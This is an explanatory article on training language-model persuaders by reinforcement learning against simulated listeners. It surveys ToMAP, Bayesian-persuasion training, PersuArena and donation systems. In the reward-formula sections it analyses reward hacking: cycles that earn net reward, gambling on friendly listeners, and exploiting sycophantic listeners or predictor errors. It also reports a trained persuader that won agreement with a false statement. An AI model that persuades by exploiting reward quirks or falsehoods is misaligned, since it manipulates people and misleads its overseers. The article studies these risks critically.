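# Training persuasive language models on simulated audiences

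## What is a simulated audience, and why train a persuader on one?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers can train such a model to persuade by having it argue with other language models that play listeners, and rewarding it when the listeners' stated opinions move. The model being trained is the persuader. Each model it argues with is a simulated listener (papers also use "persuadee", "receiver" or "target"), and the listeners whose reactions serve as training feedback form a simulated audience. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026 and train small open models, which anyone can download, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

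### One conversation and its reward

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2026) includes a conversation about the claim that raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour will increase unemployment and hurt small businesses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, plays the listener. It starts out opposed to the claim, as listeners do throughout the paper's experiments. Its average agreement with the test claims before any argument was between 25 and 33 out of 100.

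The training program asks the listener how far it agrees with the claim, and then with the opposite claim, offering five answers from "Disagree" to "Agree" each time. The persuader, a model with 3 billion parameters, argues that retailers and hotels cannot afford the extra cost and will cut jobs. The listener replies that moderate increases have not consistently led to job losses, and that firms adapt with small price rises and lower staff turnover. After two more rounds, the listener concedes that an abrupt rise could have unwanted results. The program then asks both questions again, and agreement has risen by 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1, or three steps in total across the two answers. The opinion shift is this change in agreement from before the conversation to after it.

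This conversation, shortened for print, comes from a test of a finished persuader. During training, the program takes a rating after every reply from the listener and converts each change in the rating into a number, called the reward. The next section explains the complications of this conversion.

### How a reward changes the persuader

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to take actions that led to higher rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a persuader, the situation is the claim and the conversation so far, and the action is the next message. The language model is itself the policy, because it assigns a probability to every message it could write.

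In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a listener built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They treat the listener as part of the environment, like the board and rules for a chess program, so only the persuader's parameters change during training. After a batch of conversations, the algorithm makes the messages that earned more reward than expected a little more probable and the others a little less, without anyone specifying which arguments the persuader should use.

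Training needs a baseline to judge whether an attempt earned more reward than expected. Han and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which a second network learns to estimate the expected reward. Group-relative training, whose best-known version is GRPO, drops that network and compares several attempts at the same task with each other. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) runs four conversations from each starting scenario and scores each one against its group.

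Both teams also charge the persuader for drifting away from the model it started as. With π for the persuader's policy, π₀ for the original model's and r for the reward, training maximises

J(π) = E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the persuader comes to favour text that the original model would rarely have written. The constant β is the weight on this penalty. Han and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Liu and colleagues to 0.05. According to *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020), the reason for such a penalty is that a model that moves too far from its starting point may lose its fluency. For example, if an ungrammatical string of words happened to raise the listener's rating, the reward alone would favour it. The penalty keeps the persuader's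 language close to ordinary language, but it does not depend on whether the persuader's arguments are true.

### Making a listener out of a prompt

Developers don't need to train the listener. They take an existing model and write a prompt, the instructions that a model receives before it answers. Han and colleagues use a minimal prompt with no biography. It tells the listener that it is Bob, a "sensible AI agent", who should support or oppose the claim while considering the quality of the other side's arguments.

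Most simulated audiences go further and give each listener a persona, a description of somebody for the model to act out. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for an audience of twenty personas, all played by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt contains an instruction to immerse itself in a character and respond exactly as that character would, followed by a short biography and a task, such as buying one of two products. One sample biography describes Dorothy, who lives in Kansas and loves her dog Toto, and another describes a British actor who is sick of the catchphrase from an old role. Both are film characters, so they are not a representative sample of American shoppers. A second version of the experiment replaces the biography with a line of facts, such as age 27, male, low education, urban, low income. El and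 Zou drew these facts at random with equal chances, so that audience does not match any real population either.

*Position* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of language models as stand-ins for research subjects, reports that demographic prompts ("You are a 40-year old Hispanic man") make the answers more varied. But these prompts can also push the model towards stereotypes, and small changes of wording can change the answers a good deal. Longer personas seem to work better. In one study the review describes, Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into the prompts. The simulations then predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. That is impressive, but it concerns opinions people already hold, while a persuader's reward depends on how opinions change under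 argument. A simulation could predict existing opinions well and still get those changes wrong.

Liu and colleagues try to build this change into their simulated listener. They argue that in plain role-play the listener's behaviour depends on the underlying model's tendencies, which makes it unrealistically compliant or arbitrarily stubborn. They therefore give their listener, played by Qwen3-14B, a hidden psychological profile that includes a level of trust and one of four sources of resistance: a firm belief, a threat to identity, a dislike of pressure, or ambivalence. Rules in the prompt govern how the listener reacts. For example, a strategy repeated more than twice without progress permanently stops working. The persuader never sees the profile and has to infer it from the replies. The concepts come from the psychology literature, but Liu and colleagues chose the specific rules, such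 as the threshold of two. A persuader trained on this listener learns those rules as well as whatever is accurate in the psychology.

### Why not use people?

Researchers train persuaders on simulated audiences mostly because training requires so much data. Liu and colleagues use 1,800 scenarios with four conversations each and go through the set twice, for a total of 14,400 conversations of up to six turns. Han and colleagues make 200 updates on batches of 128 examples. Each update takes about 400 seconds, so the run takes about 22 hours on five graphics processors.

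El and Zou recruited forty people at $12 an hour to compare two models' product descriptions, and ended up with 925 usable choices. In their simulated audience, each of twenty personas judges a pair of pitches for each of 1,024 products. This produces 20,480 choices for a single training run, and the training takes one or two hours on one processor.

Using human listeners also poses problems that more money would not solve. Reinforcement learning needs reactions to what the persuader writes now, and the persuader changes with every update, so old ratings become outdated. Group-relative training needs several attempts on the same listener from the same starting point. A program can reset a simulated listener to its state before the conversation, but a person who has heard one attempt starts the next from a different point. Anthis and colleagues also point to common problems in survey research,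 such as unrepresentative samples and people who do not respond.

Simulating an audience was not practical a few years ago. In 2020, Shi and colleagues wanted to train a system that asks people to donate to the charity Save the Children. They decided against using a simulator because designing one with sufficiently diverse responses was, they wrote, "as hard as building the persuasion system itself". Instead, they applied reinforcement learning to 1,017 recorded conversations between humans. Their model, built on GPT-2, proposed several replies at each point in a conversation. The human's actual reply earned the highest reward, a reply with a recognisable persuasion strategy earned a middling one, and replies that repeated or contradicted earlier statements earned the least. Because no listener responded to the model during training, it could learn to sound like a competent fundraiser without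 learning which replies persuade people to donate.

Large language models have made simulated listeners easier to build, since a prompt now produces a fluent and varied one in minutes. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a persuader to ask for donations, with a language model playing the potential donor. The reward rises when the listener agrees to donate and falls when it withdraws that agreement. The ease of making such a listener doesn't show that it is good enough, which was the concern Shi and colleagues raised.

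The low cost of simulated audiences also attracts political campaigns. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, a podcast episode of 16 August, Karpas (2026) described focus groups of AI personas as a coming tool for campaigns, which could use them to test messages, among other things. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, told Karpas that internal brainstorming with such groups carries almost no risk, but that a party should not use one to decide whether to enter an alliance. Novelli also warned that language models reproduce average behaviour well and outliers badly. When a campaign tests messages this way, a person still chooses among the drafts, whereas training removes that person and adjusts the persuader to fit the simulated audience's preferences.

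### Three places a persuasion reward can come from

To tune a chat assistant, developers usually have people compare sample answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their preferences. Its predictions serve as the reward when the assistant is trained. The closest equivalent in the persuasion work covered here is a classifier that Shi and colleagues trained on one human expert's choices, though they used it to pick the system's replies and not as a reward. The expert held ten conversations with the system and marked every acceptable reply among ten candidates at each turn, which produced 1,077 labelled replies in three hours. The classifier agreed with the expert on 79.4% of the replies set aside for checking. A model of this kind predicts what people approve of, and people may well approve of an argument that doesn't change their opinion.

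Another option is a judge, a language model that reads a message or a transcript and grades its quality. In *Must Read*, a survey of the field, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) treat judging persuasion and being persuaded as separate roles for an AI system. The distinction matters here because a judge has no opinion of its own for the message to change. Cheng and You cite a finding by Durmus and colleagues that models' scores for persuasiveness did not correlate well with human judgments. Liu and colleagues object that judges are expensive and detached from the conversation they grade, but their own reward for a conversation's outcome still adds a judge's grade to the value of the listener's decision.

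The reward in the minimum-wage conversation is based on the change in the listener's own rating, so a clumsy argument that raises the rating scores higher than an eloquent one that leaves it unchanged. El and Zou use a slightly different setup, in which simulated customers and voters choose between two messages. Their choices show which message is more attractive, but not whether either one changed anyone's mind.

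### What a moved rating means

When a simulated audience reports a change of opinion, the report is text generated by a language model and has no guaranteed link to any human's belief. A person's move from "Disagree" to "Neutral" on a questionnaire is also imperfect evidence, but it is evidence of a belief that may affect how that person votes or shops. Han and colleagues ask about both the claim and its opposite because language models sometimes agree with both.

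They also had human experts read 100 conversations and infer the listener's final opinion from the dialogue alone. The experts matched the listener's reported rating 78% of the time, so the ratings fit what the listener said in the conversation. But nobody measured whether the arguments persuaded the experts. Bozdag and colleagues caution that language models may not respond to influence in the ways that humans do, and Anthis and colleagues list sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to, among the main obstacles to realistic simulation.

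Training makes this worse than it would be in an ordinary survey, because it pushes the persuader toward whatever raises the rating, whether that is a good reason or a quirk of the listener. The quirks differ between models. Han and colleagues print two more conversations on the minimum wage, with other models as listeners. Phi-4 did not move at all, and Llama 3.1 moved 0.25 in the wrong direction. Three conversations prove little, but they show how much the score can depend on which model plays the listener.

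For some purposes, the goal is a high rating from a model. El and Zou imagine marketplaces in which one company's AI sells to a customer's AI, so a simulated customer accurately represents the buyer. A developer who wants to persuade people also needs transfer to people, meaning that improvements learned on simulated listeners appear with human participants too. Higher scores from the training listener (the model that supplied the reward) or from an unseen listener built on a different model are not yet evidence of transfer to people.

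## How does a listener's change of opinion become a reward?

There are many ways to turn a change of rating into a reward, and the formula affects which changes the persuader learns to produce. Han and colleagues, who presented ToMAP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, published their full formula, so anyone can work out by hand which changes it rewards.

### Two questions, one score

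Before each of its two ratings, on the claim and on the opposite claim, the listener writes down some thoughts. The program numbers the five possible answers from 0 ("Disagree") to 4 ("Agree"). GPT-4o wrote both statements beforehand, under the instruction that one person could support only one of them. With Q for the claim and ¬Q for its opposite, the balanced score is

S = 0.5 + (agreement with Q − agreement with ¬Q) / 8

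The score runs from 0 (complete rejection) to 1 (complete support) in steps of one eighth. A listener that answers 1 to the claim and 3 to its opposite scores 0.5 + (1 − 3)/8 = 0.25, which is about the training listener's average starting score.

The rating of the opposite claim matters when a listener agrees with both claims. Suppose a flattering message makes the listener more agreeable about everything, so both ratings rise from 1 to 3. A reward based on the original claim alone would be large, but in the balanced score the two increases cancel and S stays at 0.5.

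This prevents one easy way of earning reward, but it doesn't prevent sycophancy towards the persuader. If the persuader argues for a claim, a sycophantic listener will accept it and reject its opposite, which raises the score just as a good argument would. The score also doesn't distinguish a listener that is neutral on both statements from one that fully agrees with both, since each gets 0.5.

### What one step is worth

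The program compares the score before the persuader's message, S₀, with the score after the listener's reply, S₁. The reward is

- (S₁ − S₀) / (1 − S₀) if agreement rose or stayed the same
- (S₁ − S₀) / S₀ if agreement fell

A rise therefore counts as a share of the room left above the starting score, and a fall as a share of the room below it. The result always lies between −1 and 1. Each move in this table changes agreement by the same quarter of the scale:

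| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 to 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.50 to 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 to 0.00 | −1.00 |

Han and colleagues divide in this way because they expect agreement to be harder to raise when it is already high. As a result, the same rise in agreement receives a larger reward when the listener starts closer to full agreement. Any message that ends in full agreement receives a reward of exactly 1, whether the listener started at 0.75 or at 0.25.

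The formula is undefined only when the listener fully agrees both before and after the message, because it then divides zero by zero. Han and colleagues set the reward to 0 for a special case of this sort, but they describe it as two scores of 0, where the formula works normally.

The division also changes which risks are worth taking. At a starting score of 0.25, a rise of one eighth gives a reward of 0.17 and a fall of one eighth gives −0.5, so a message has to succeed three times out of four to break even. At 0.75, the rise gives 0.5 and the fall gives −0.17, so one success in four is enough. In general, when the possible rise and fall are the same size, the break-even chance of success is 1 − S₀, where S₀ is the starting score. If a message raises a listener's score from 0.75 by one eighth in 30% of cases and lowers it by one eighth in the other 70%, its expected reward is 0.3 × 0.5 −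 0.7 × 0.167, or about 0.03. Training would favour this message even though it lowers agreement on average.

This follows from the arithmetic, and Han and colleagues don't report looking for it. It probably mattered little in their experiments, because few conversations likely stayed at such high scores for long. On the training topics, the trained persuader moved the average listener from about 0.25 to only about 0.48 in three turns.

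### Can a persuader profit by going in circles?

Suppose that agreement rises from a to b and then falls back to a. The listener ends up where it started, so a sensible reward would come to zero. The formula gives

(b − a)/(1 − a) − (b − a)/b = (b − a)(a + b − 1) / (b(1 − a))

Every factor here is positive except possibly a + b − 1, so the round trip has a positive net reward whenever a + b is greater than 1. A rise from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a reward of 0.5 and the fall back gives −0.33, for a net reward of 0.17. A round trip between 0.75 and 1 gives a net reward of 0.75. When a + b is less than 1, the net reward is negative, and going from 0.25 to 0.5 and back gives −0.17. A reward equal to the difference S₁ − S₀ would avoid this problem, because the rises and falls in a conversation would always add up to the final score minus the first.

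A persuader trained to maximise its total reward over a conversation could learn to repeatedly let a friendly listener's agreement fall and then win it back. ToMAP's training removes this incentive by scoring each turn separately. It treats every point in a conversation as its own task, takes the conversation so far as given, and rewards only the change in agreement that follows the next message. The cycle requires a message that lowers agreement. That message earns a negative reward, which the later recovery does not offset, so training makes it less likely.

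Han and colleagues chose single turns because they found it difficult to optimise over whole conversations and thought that doing so would need a much more complex design. The protection against cycles is a by-product of this choice, and it would disappear if somebody kept the formula but added up the rewards across turns. Using single turns also doesn't remove the incentive to gamble with friendly listeners, because that incentive exists within a single turn.

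Scoring each turn separately keeps the persuader from learning moves that help only in later turns. A question that draws out the listener's real objection may leave the rating unchanged that turn but make the next argument far more effective. ToMAP's training doesn't credit the question for that later gain. Liu and colleagues also want a signal after every turn, but they take it from inside the listener model instead of asking it questions.

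### Small payments for good form

The persuader writes a private plan first and then the argument that the listener sees. Four smaller terms in the reward regulate this output:

r = r(persuasion) + 0.1 × [r(format) + r(tags) + r(repetition) + r(length)]

The format term is 1 if the output follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. The tag term adds 0.25 for each of four layout markers that appears exactly once. For repetition, the program measures the share, τ, of the argument's eight-token sequences that already appeared in earlier turns (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). If τ exceeds 0.1, the repetition term is 0.1 − τ. An argument loses 1/200 for each token over 200, up to a maximum of 0.5.

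Correct layout adds 0.2 to the reward after multiplication by 0.1. This is more than the 0.17 for moving a listener one step up from 0.25, so the reward strongly favors learning the layout early. The penalties are much smaller. Copying an earlier message word for word subtracts 0.09, and the longest possible ramble subtracts 0.05. Repeating an argument therefore still increases the total reward if it moves the listener by even one step.

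Han and colleagues added the penalty because their model tended to repeat itself, but this didn't fully solve the problem. In a run of plain reinforcement learning, the overlap between consecutive turns rose to 12% late in training. By the formula, the penalty for a 12% overlap is 0.002.

### Telling the persuader what the listener thinks

ToMAP stands for Theory of Mind Augmented Persuader. "Theory of mind" is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Han and colleagues argue that language models neglect this when they persuade, and repeat their first argument instead of answering the listener's objections. ToMAP adds two components that supply the missing information about what the listener believes and wants.

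The first, the counterclaim predictor, is only a prompt for the persuader's own model to give reasons why another debater might support the opposite claim. ToMAP uses three of these reasons. To check whether they resemble the listener's real reasons, Han and colleagues asked three listener models for their own lists and compared the meanings with a text encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers. The average similarity was between 73.7% and 74.7%. This figure is hard to interpret because they don't report how similar any two arguments on the same topic would be.

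The second component, the attitude predictor, estimates how much the listener currently agrees with each counterclaim. The encoder converts the conversation and the counterclaim into numbers, and a small network with about 4 million parameters chooses one of the five answers. Han and colleagues trained this network on 25,300 examples from conversations with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the answers that model gave. In testing, the network picked the exact answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% for a prompted GPT-4o, 21.7% for the prompted 3-billion-parameter model, and the 20% expected from random guessing.

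The program puts both results at the top of the persuader's prompt. In an example about abolishing the office of US vice president, the prompt lists the listener's agreement as 7 out of 8 with the argument that the vice president takes over if the president dies, and 4 out of 8 with the argument about casting the deciding vote in the Senate. A persuader that can use these numbers might attack the second argument, where the listener is undecided. The prompt also includes a warning not to accept the listener's claims.

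### Results on the training listener

In the experiments, the persuader is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the training listener is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The roughly 18,200 training claims come from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Han and colleagues test on other claims from the forum, on a set that the AI company Anthropic compiled to measure persuasiveness, and on args.me, a collection from online debate sites. For the tests, they drop the division and report the opinion shift after three turns each, multiplied by 100.

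The table gives the results from the paper's 2025 version with the training listener. The last column is the plain average of the three test sets.

| Persuader | ChangeMyView | Anthropic | args.me | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 3B model | 12.75 | 5.66 | 6.90 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.36 | 7.62 | 9.51 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.04 | 7.81 | 10.34 | 11.4 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 16.42 | 8.92 | 10.77 | 12.0 |
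| With counterclaims, no attitudes | 15.57 | 9.55 | 10.45 | 11.9 |
| ToMAP, random attitudes | 21.63 | 14.66 | 17.17 | 17.8 |
| ToMAP, all attitudes at maximum | 21.69 | 16.14 | 16.55 | 18.1 |
| ToMAP, true attitudes | 23.57 | 17.05 | 16.65 | 19.1 |
| ToMAP | 23.01 | 15.82 | 18.75 | 19.2 |

Plain reinforcement learning, which uses the reward but neither predictor, raises the average shift from 8.4 to 12.0. With this training, a model with 3 billion parameters outperforms GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, neither of which was trained against this listener. ToMAP reaches 19.2, but its lead depends on the listener. Plain reinforcement learning did better than ToMAP against Llama 3.1 8B, a listener that neither persuader was trained against.

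The results with false attitudes count against Han and colleagues' conclusion that the attitude predictor is crucial. When random numbers replace the predictions, the trained ToMAP persuader still averages 17.8 and keeps about four fifths of its lead over plain reinforcement learning. Telling it that the listener fully agrees with every counterclaim lowers its average no more than the random numbers do. The true attitudes, which Han and colleagues got by asking the listener, work no better than the predicted ones. Counterclaims without attitudes do no better than plain reinforcement learning, which appears to support the conclusion that the predictor is crucial.

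Training with attitudes in the prompt seems to have produced a better persuader, but its performance depends little on whether the attitudes are right. Perhaps the model learned to address particular counterclaims when it was trained with attitude scores, and kept doing so whatever scores it was later given. Some of the difference could also be due to chance, because Han and colleagues trained the version without attitudes separately, and the three trials behind each figure repeat only the test, not the training.

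When Han and colleagues gave the counterclaims and attitudes to the untrained model, its results barely improved and sometimes got worse. But the trained ToMAP persuader did worse in most tests when they took this information away.

The gap between ToMAP and plain reinforcement learning is bigger in longer conversations. Over ten turns, the persuader trained with plain reinforcement learning stopped gaining after the first few turns, then lost ground and finished only about 1 point ahead of the untrained model. ToMAP kept gaining and finished 10.6 points ahead of plain reinforcement learning. One effective argument is evidently not enough for ten turns, and ToMAP repeated itself less.

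Han and colleagues also had GPT-4o label the techniques in each persuader's messages. ToMAP sought common ground, made concessions and answered objections in advance more often than the untrained model, and relied less on rhetoric and on appeals to what other people think. The first three techniques can work within a single message, so training with a reward that covers only the next turn can still teach them.

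### Choosing what to reveal

Cheng and You's 2026 paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations takes its design from Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In this theory, a sender can influence a receiver only by choosing what information to provide. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal in each case. The receiver knows the rule, updates its beliefs correctly and then does what is best for itself.

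In the standard example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3 and convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. Without any evidence, the judge always acquits. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by choosing an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It then points to guilt in 60% of cases, and half of those defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts them all. The prosecutor gets these convictions without lying, and without the judge making an error of reasoning.

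In the theory's notation, μ₀ is the receiver's belief at the start, μ is its belief after the signal, and v̂(μ) is what the sender gains when the receiver acts on μ. The sender chooses how the possible beliefs are distributed in order to

maximise E[v̂(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀

Under the constraint, the receiver's beliefs must average out to the starting belief. In the example, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. As long as the receiver reasons correctly, a sender can spread those beliefs out to its own advantage but can't raise their average.

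The version with language models is much looser. Cheng and You prompt one model to act as a fully rational sender who knows the true state of the world, and assign it a claim to argue for, such as that the law should not ban social media for children under 16. They give the sender no private facts to reveal or withhold, and it doesn't commit to any rule. They prompt the receiver to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and tell it that the sender uses information objectively. Nothing in the training makes this true, and in practice the sender is an ordinary persuader arguing for its assigned side.

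The reward is simpler than ToMAP's. The receiver rates its support for the claim from 1 to 7, and the sender's reward is the final rating minus the initial one. A move from 2 to 3 is rewarded as much as a move from 6 to 7, and there is no reward if the rating ends where it began. Subtracting the initial rating has little effect on what the sender learns, because the algorithm already compares each message's reward with the reward it expects from the same starting point. The sender therefore learns to get the final rating as high as possible.

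One printed example uses the claim that ice melts into liquid water when sufficiently heated. The receiver is, oddly, neutral on this at first, and it stays neutral after the untrained sender writes a short paragraph on thermodynamics. The sender trained with PPO writes so much that the program cuts it off, and its message includes the false statement that further heating gradually raises the melting point. The receiver moves towards support and credits the explanation. The claim is true, but the same movement towards a false claim would have earned the same reward. The sender trained with GRPO also writes a much longer message and produces the same movement, but one example can't establish what training usually teaches.

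Cheng and You trained their Llama 3.2 sender on about 2,700 claims, against a Llama 3.1 receiver. In three-round conversations, training with either algorithm raised the average gain on the seven-point scale from 0.21 to 0.38. With a single message, the gain rose only from −0.01 to 0.03. Without any special training, GPT-4o gained 0.62 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 against the same receiver over three rounds. The three-round improvement of 0.17 from training is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 7, similar to the 3.6 points out of 100 that plain reinforcement learning added in ToMAP, though the listeners and topics differ.

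Cheng and You also tested whether their receiver reacts plausibly. They paid 45 people to read a total of 149 conversations between DeepSeek-R1 and the receiver and judge each change in the receiver's opinion. The readers found the direction of the change reasonable in 77% of cases after the first round and 85% after the third. However, they were judging the receiver's reactions and might have reacted differently themselves.

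Their results also bear on ToMAP's division, which assumes that sympathetic listeners are harder to move. The theory predicts that persuasion works best on a listener with an intermediate belief, and in the experiments, gains were generally larger when the listener started with medium to high confidence in the claim. If that holds for other listeners, sympathetic ones are not always harder to move, and the formula may give extra reward for easy persuasion.

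### Choosing a strategy and keeping the agreement

The donation system that Zeng and colleagues published in January 2026 learns only to choose among 27 persuasion strategies at each turn, such as appealing to logic or to the charity's credibility. The program then looks for a suitable line among those spoken by human fundraisers in the recorded Save the Children conversations, which Shi and colleagues also used. It scores each candidate on how well it fits the conversation, deducts points if it resembles other candidates, and has a language model write a line only if none fits well enough. When the listener asks about the charity, the system answers from templates. This design limits the persuader's ability to invent odd wording that happens to sway the listener, though it could still learn an odd sequence of strategies.

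A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters plays the potential donor. The persuader also gets an estimate of the donor's personality, which a small network updates after every exchange. The estimate is 81 numbers that summarise 32 traits, including personality scores, moral attitudes and values. The people in the original recordings had answered surveys about these traits, so the network could learn to connect traits with what people say.

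Unlike ToMAP, this system looks beyond the current turn. It estimates a value Q for every strategy in every situation, and moves each estimate towards

reward now + 0.99 × Q(the best strategy at the next turn)

Because the value of the next turn already includes the value of later ones, a strategy that earns nothing now can still score well if it leads to a donation. A system that plans ahead like this could exploit a reward formula that pays for cycles, so it matters how the reward treats a listener that agrees and then backs out. Zeng and colleagues use

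r = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

The last term penalizes a broken promise, which a rating taken straight after each message can't do. But the penalty has only half the weight of agreement, so if the terms use the same scale, a persuader that wins an agreement and then loses it still gains a net 0.2. The statistics on the recordings also count people who gave money without having agreed to as having changed their minds. If the penalty follows the same definition, it punishes the persuader for an unexpected donation.

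A larger weakness is that the program uses small networks to predict these three quantities from the text of the conversation rather than observing them, and the predictions are poor. The donation predictor explains about 16% of the variation in the recorded outcomes, and the change-of-mind predictor explains about 6%. Agreement accounts for 40% of the weight in the reward, but its predictor explains only 1.5% of the variation, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

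The simulated donor can be unreliable too. In a sample conversation, the fundraiser asks how much the donor would like to give. The donor replies as if it were the fundraiser, asking whether $2 would feel comfortable and adding that this could feed five children for a month. The system's classifier labels this reply as an offer to donate.

Zeng and colleagues trained their system on 1,000 simulated conversations and tested each version on 240 more. Versions with the personality estimate generally received more reward, and a version with both the estimate and the change-of-mind penalty had fewer or smaller changes of mind. These comparisons use predicted rewards, so a persuader that had learned to exploit the predictors' errors would also appear to have improved. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may affect what the persuader learns, and they did not test the persuader on human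 donors.

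## Can the reward be read from inside the listener after every turn?

A reward that arrives only at the end of a conversation doesn't show which message earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. In ordinary group-relative training, the program gives each conversation a single score, its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training applies each conversation's score to every word the persuader wrote in it. Suppose four attempts at the same scenario earn rewards of 3, −1, −1 and −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is about 1.73, so the successful conversation gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Training then makes every message in the successful conversation more likely, including any that nearly lost the listener. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) describes this signal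 as "temporally flat", because a useful question, a mistake and its later repair all receive the same credit.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that such a group adds nothing to the update, whether the task was too easy or too hard. In persuasion, four conversations can all end with the listener undecided even though one came much closer to agreement, and the persuader learns nothing from the difference.

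A program could instead compare alternative messages from the same point in a conversation, but four continuations at each of six turns would lead to 4,096 different endings. *MICA* (2026), a paper on emotional support dialogue, rejects branching for this reason, and warns that the learned value estimates used in PPO can accumulate errors over long conversations. ToMAP avoids the problem by training on single turns. Liu and colleagues keep the whole conversation and take an extra signal from the listener model after each reply.

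### A listener with written rules

The method, published in October 2026, depends on a simulation called PersuArena. In one test scenario, a hospital's chief medical officer has to convince Marcus Webb, the head of critical care, to give up a sepsis protocol that he helped pioneer. The persuader knows the situation and its own goal. It doesn't know that Webb fears a new review of two past complications, or that any hint of an administrative motive will make him more resistant. Its strongest argument is that the hospital's accreditation is at risk, but this is also the argument most likely to backfire, because it suggests an administrative motive.

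Webb's resistance comes from a firm belief, which should yield only to evidence. PersuArena's other three kinds of resistance call for different approaches. A listener whose identity is under threat needs a way to change position without losing face, and one who dislikes pressure needs a real choice. An ambivalent listener needs help sorting out conflicting motives. Besides the limit on repeated strategies, Liu and colleagues specify that commands and repetition should increase a listener's resistance during a conversation, an effect psychologists call reactance, and that a breach of trust should do more damage than a friendly act can repair.

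Each reply leaves the conversation in one of five states:

- Accept: the listener commits now.
- Conditional accept: the listener will commit once one outside item, such as a price quote, checks out.
- Reject: the request conflicts with the listener's values, or the persuader has failed to address a core concern.
- Pending: the listener is still weighing the proposal. This is the default.
- Conclude–pending: the listener ends the conversation without a clear answer, usually because it has stalled.

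To make this decision, the listener follows a checklist in the prompt, checking in order whether the conversation has stalled, whether there is a concrete request, whether the request conflicts with its values, and whether the persuader has resolved its concerns. The persuader can recover from two rejections, but a third ends the conversation. After a conditional acceptance, the persuader has about two more turns to win a full one. The program deletes any decision marker that the persuader writes, so the persuader can't declare its own success.

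Liu and colleagues wrote these rules to avoid relying on the model's own role-play, but the rules are only text in a prompt. PersuArena keeps no running number for trust or reactance, so the same model still has to detect that an argument has come up three times and respond accordingly. With every persuader they tested, at least 15% of turns lowered the listener's score. This shows that the score can fall as well as rise, but not that the listener follows the rules.

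*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that prompt text is enough. In the study, a language model rated how human several simulated listeners seemed, on a scale from 0 to 100. A plain role-playing listener scored 64.7, and one given a description of how its beliefs depend on one another scored 64.2. When a program updated the listener's beliefs by an explicit rule, the score was 81.3, close to the 80.0 for real participants. However, the three listeners had almost the same average error when compared with the beliefs that individual participants reported.

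### Three questions in a discarded copy

After each reply, the training method, PROBE-RPO, makes three copies of the conversation and adds a different yes/no question to each. The questions are whether the persuader has understood what worries the listener, whether the persuader is persuasive, and whether the listener is more open to the proposal than before. The listener model produces a single token in each copy, and the program then discards the copies, so the questions never enter the original conversation.

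This is still a way of asking the listener, as ToMAP does. The difference is that the program ignores the answer and reads the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No". For question k after turn t, the score is

s(t, k) = P(yes) − P(no)

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.9 and "No" has 0.1, the score is 0.8. Liu and colleagues call the average of the three scores the listener's belief, B(t), which runs from −1 to 1. The reward for a turn is half the change in it:

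r(t) = [B(t) − B(t − 1)] / 2

The next table follows a test conversation in which a lab manager asks a senior scientist to preregister and replicate a result before submitting a paper. In the hidden profile, the scientist resists pressure of any kind.

| Turn | Persuader's message | Understood? | Persuasive? | More open? | B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks what drives the concern | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
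| 2 | Presents the checks as credibility, not bureaucracy | −0.98 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Proposes a concrete 30-day plan | 0.99 | −0.64 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 4 | Leaves the terms to the scientist | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| 5 | Calls it a shared choice, and the scientist accepts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

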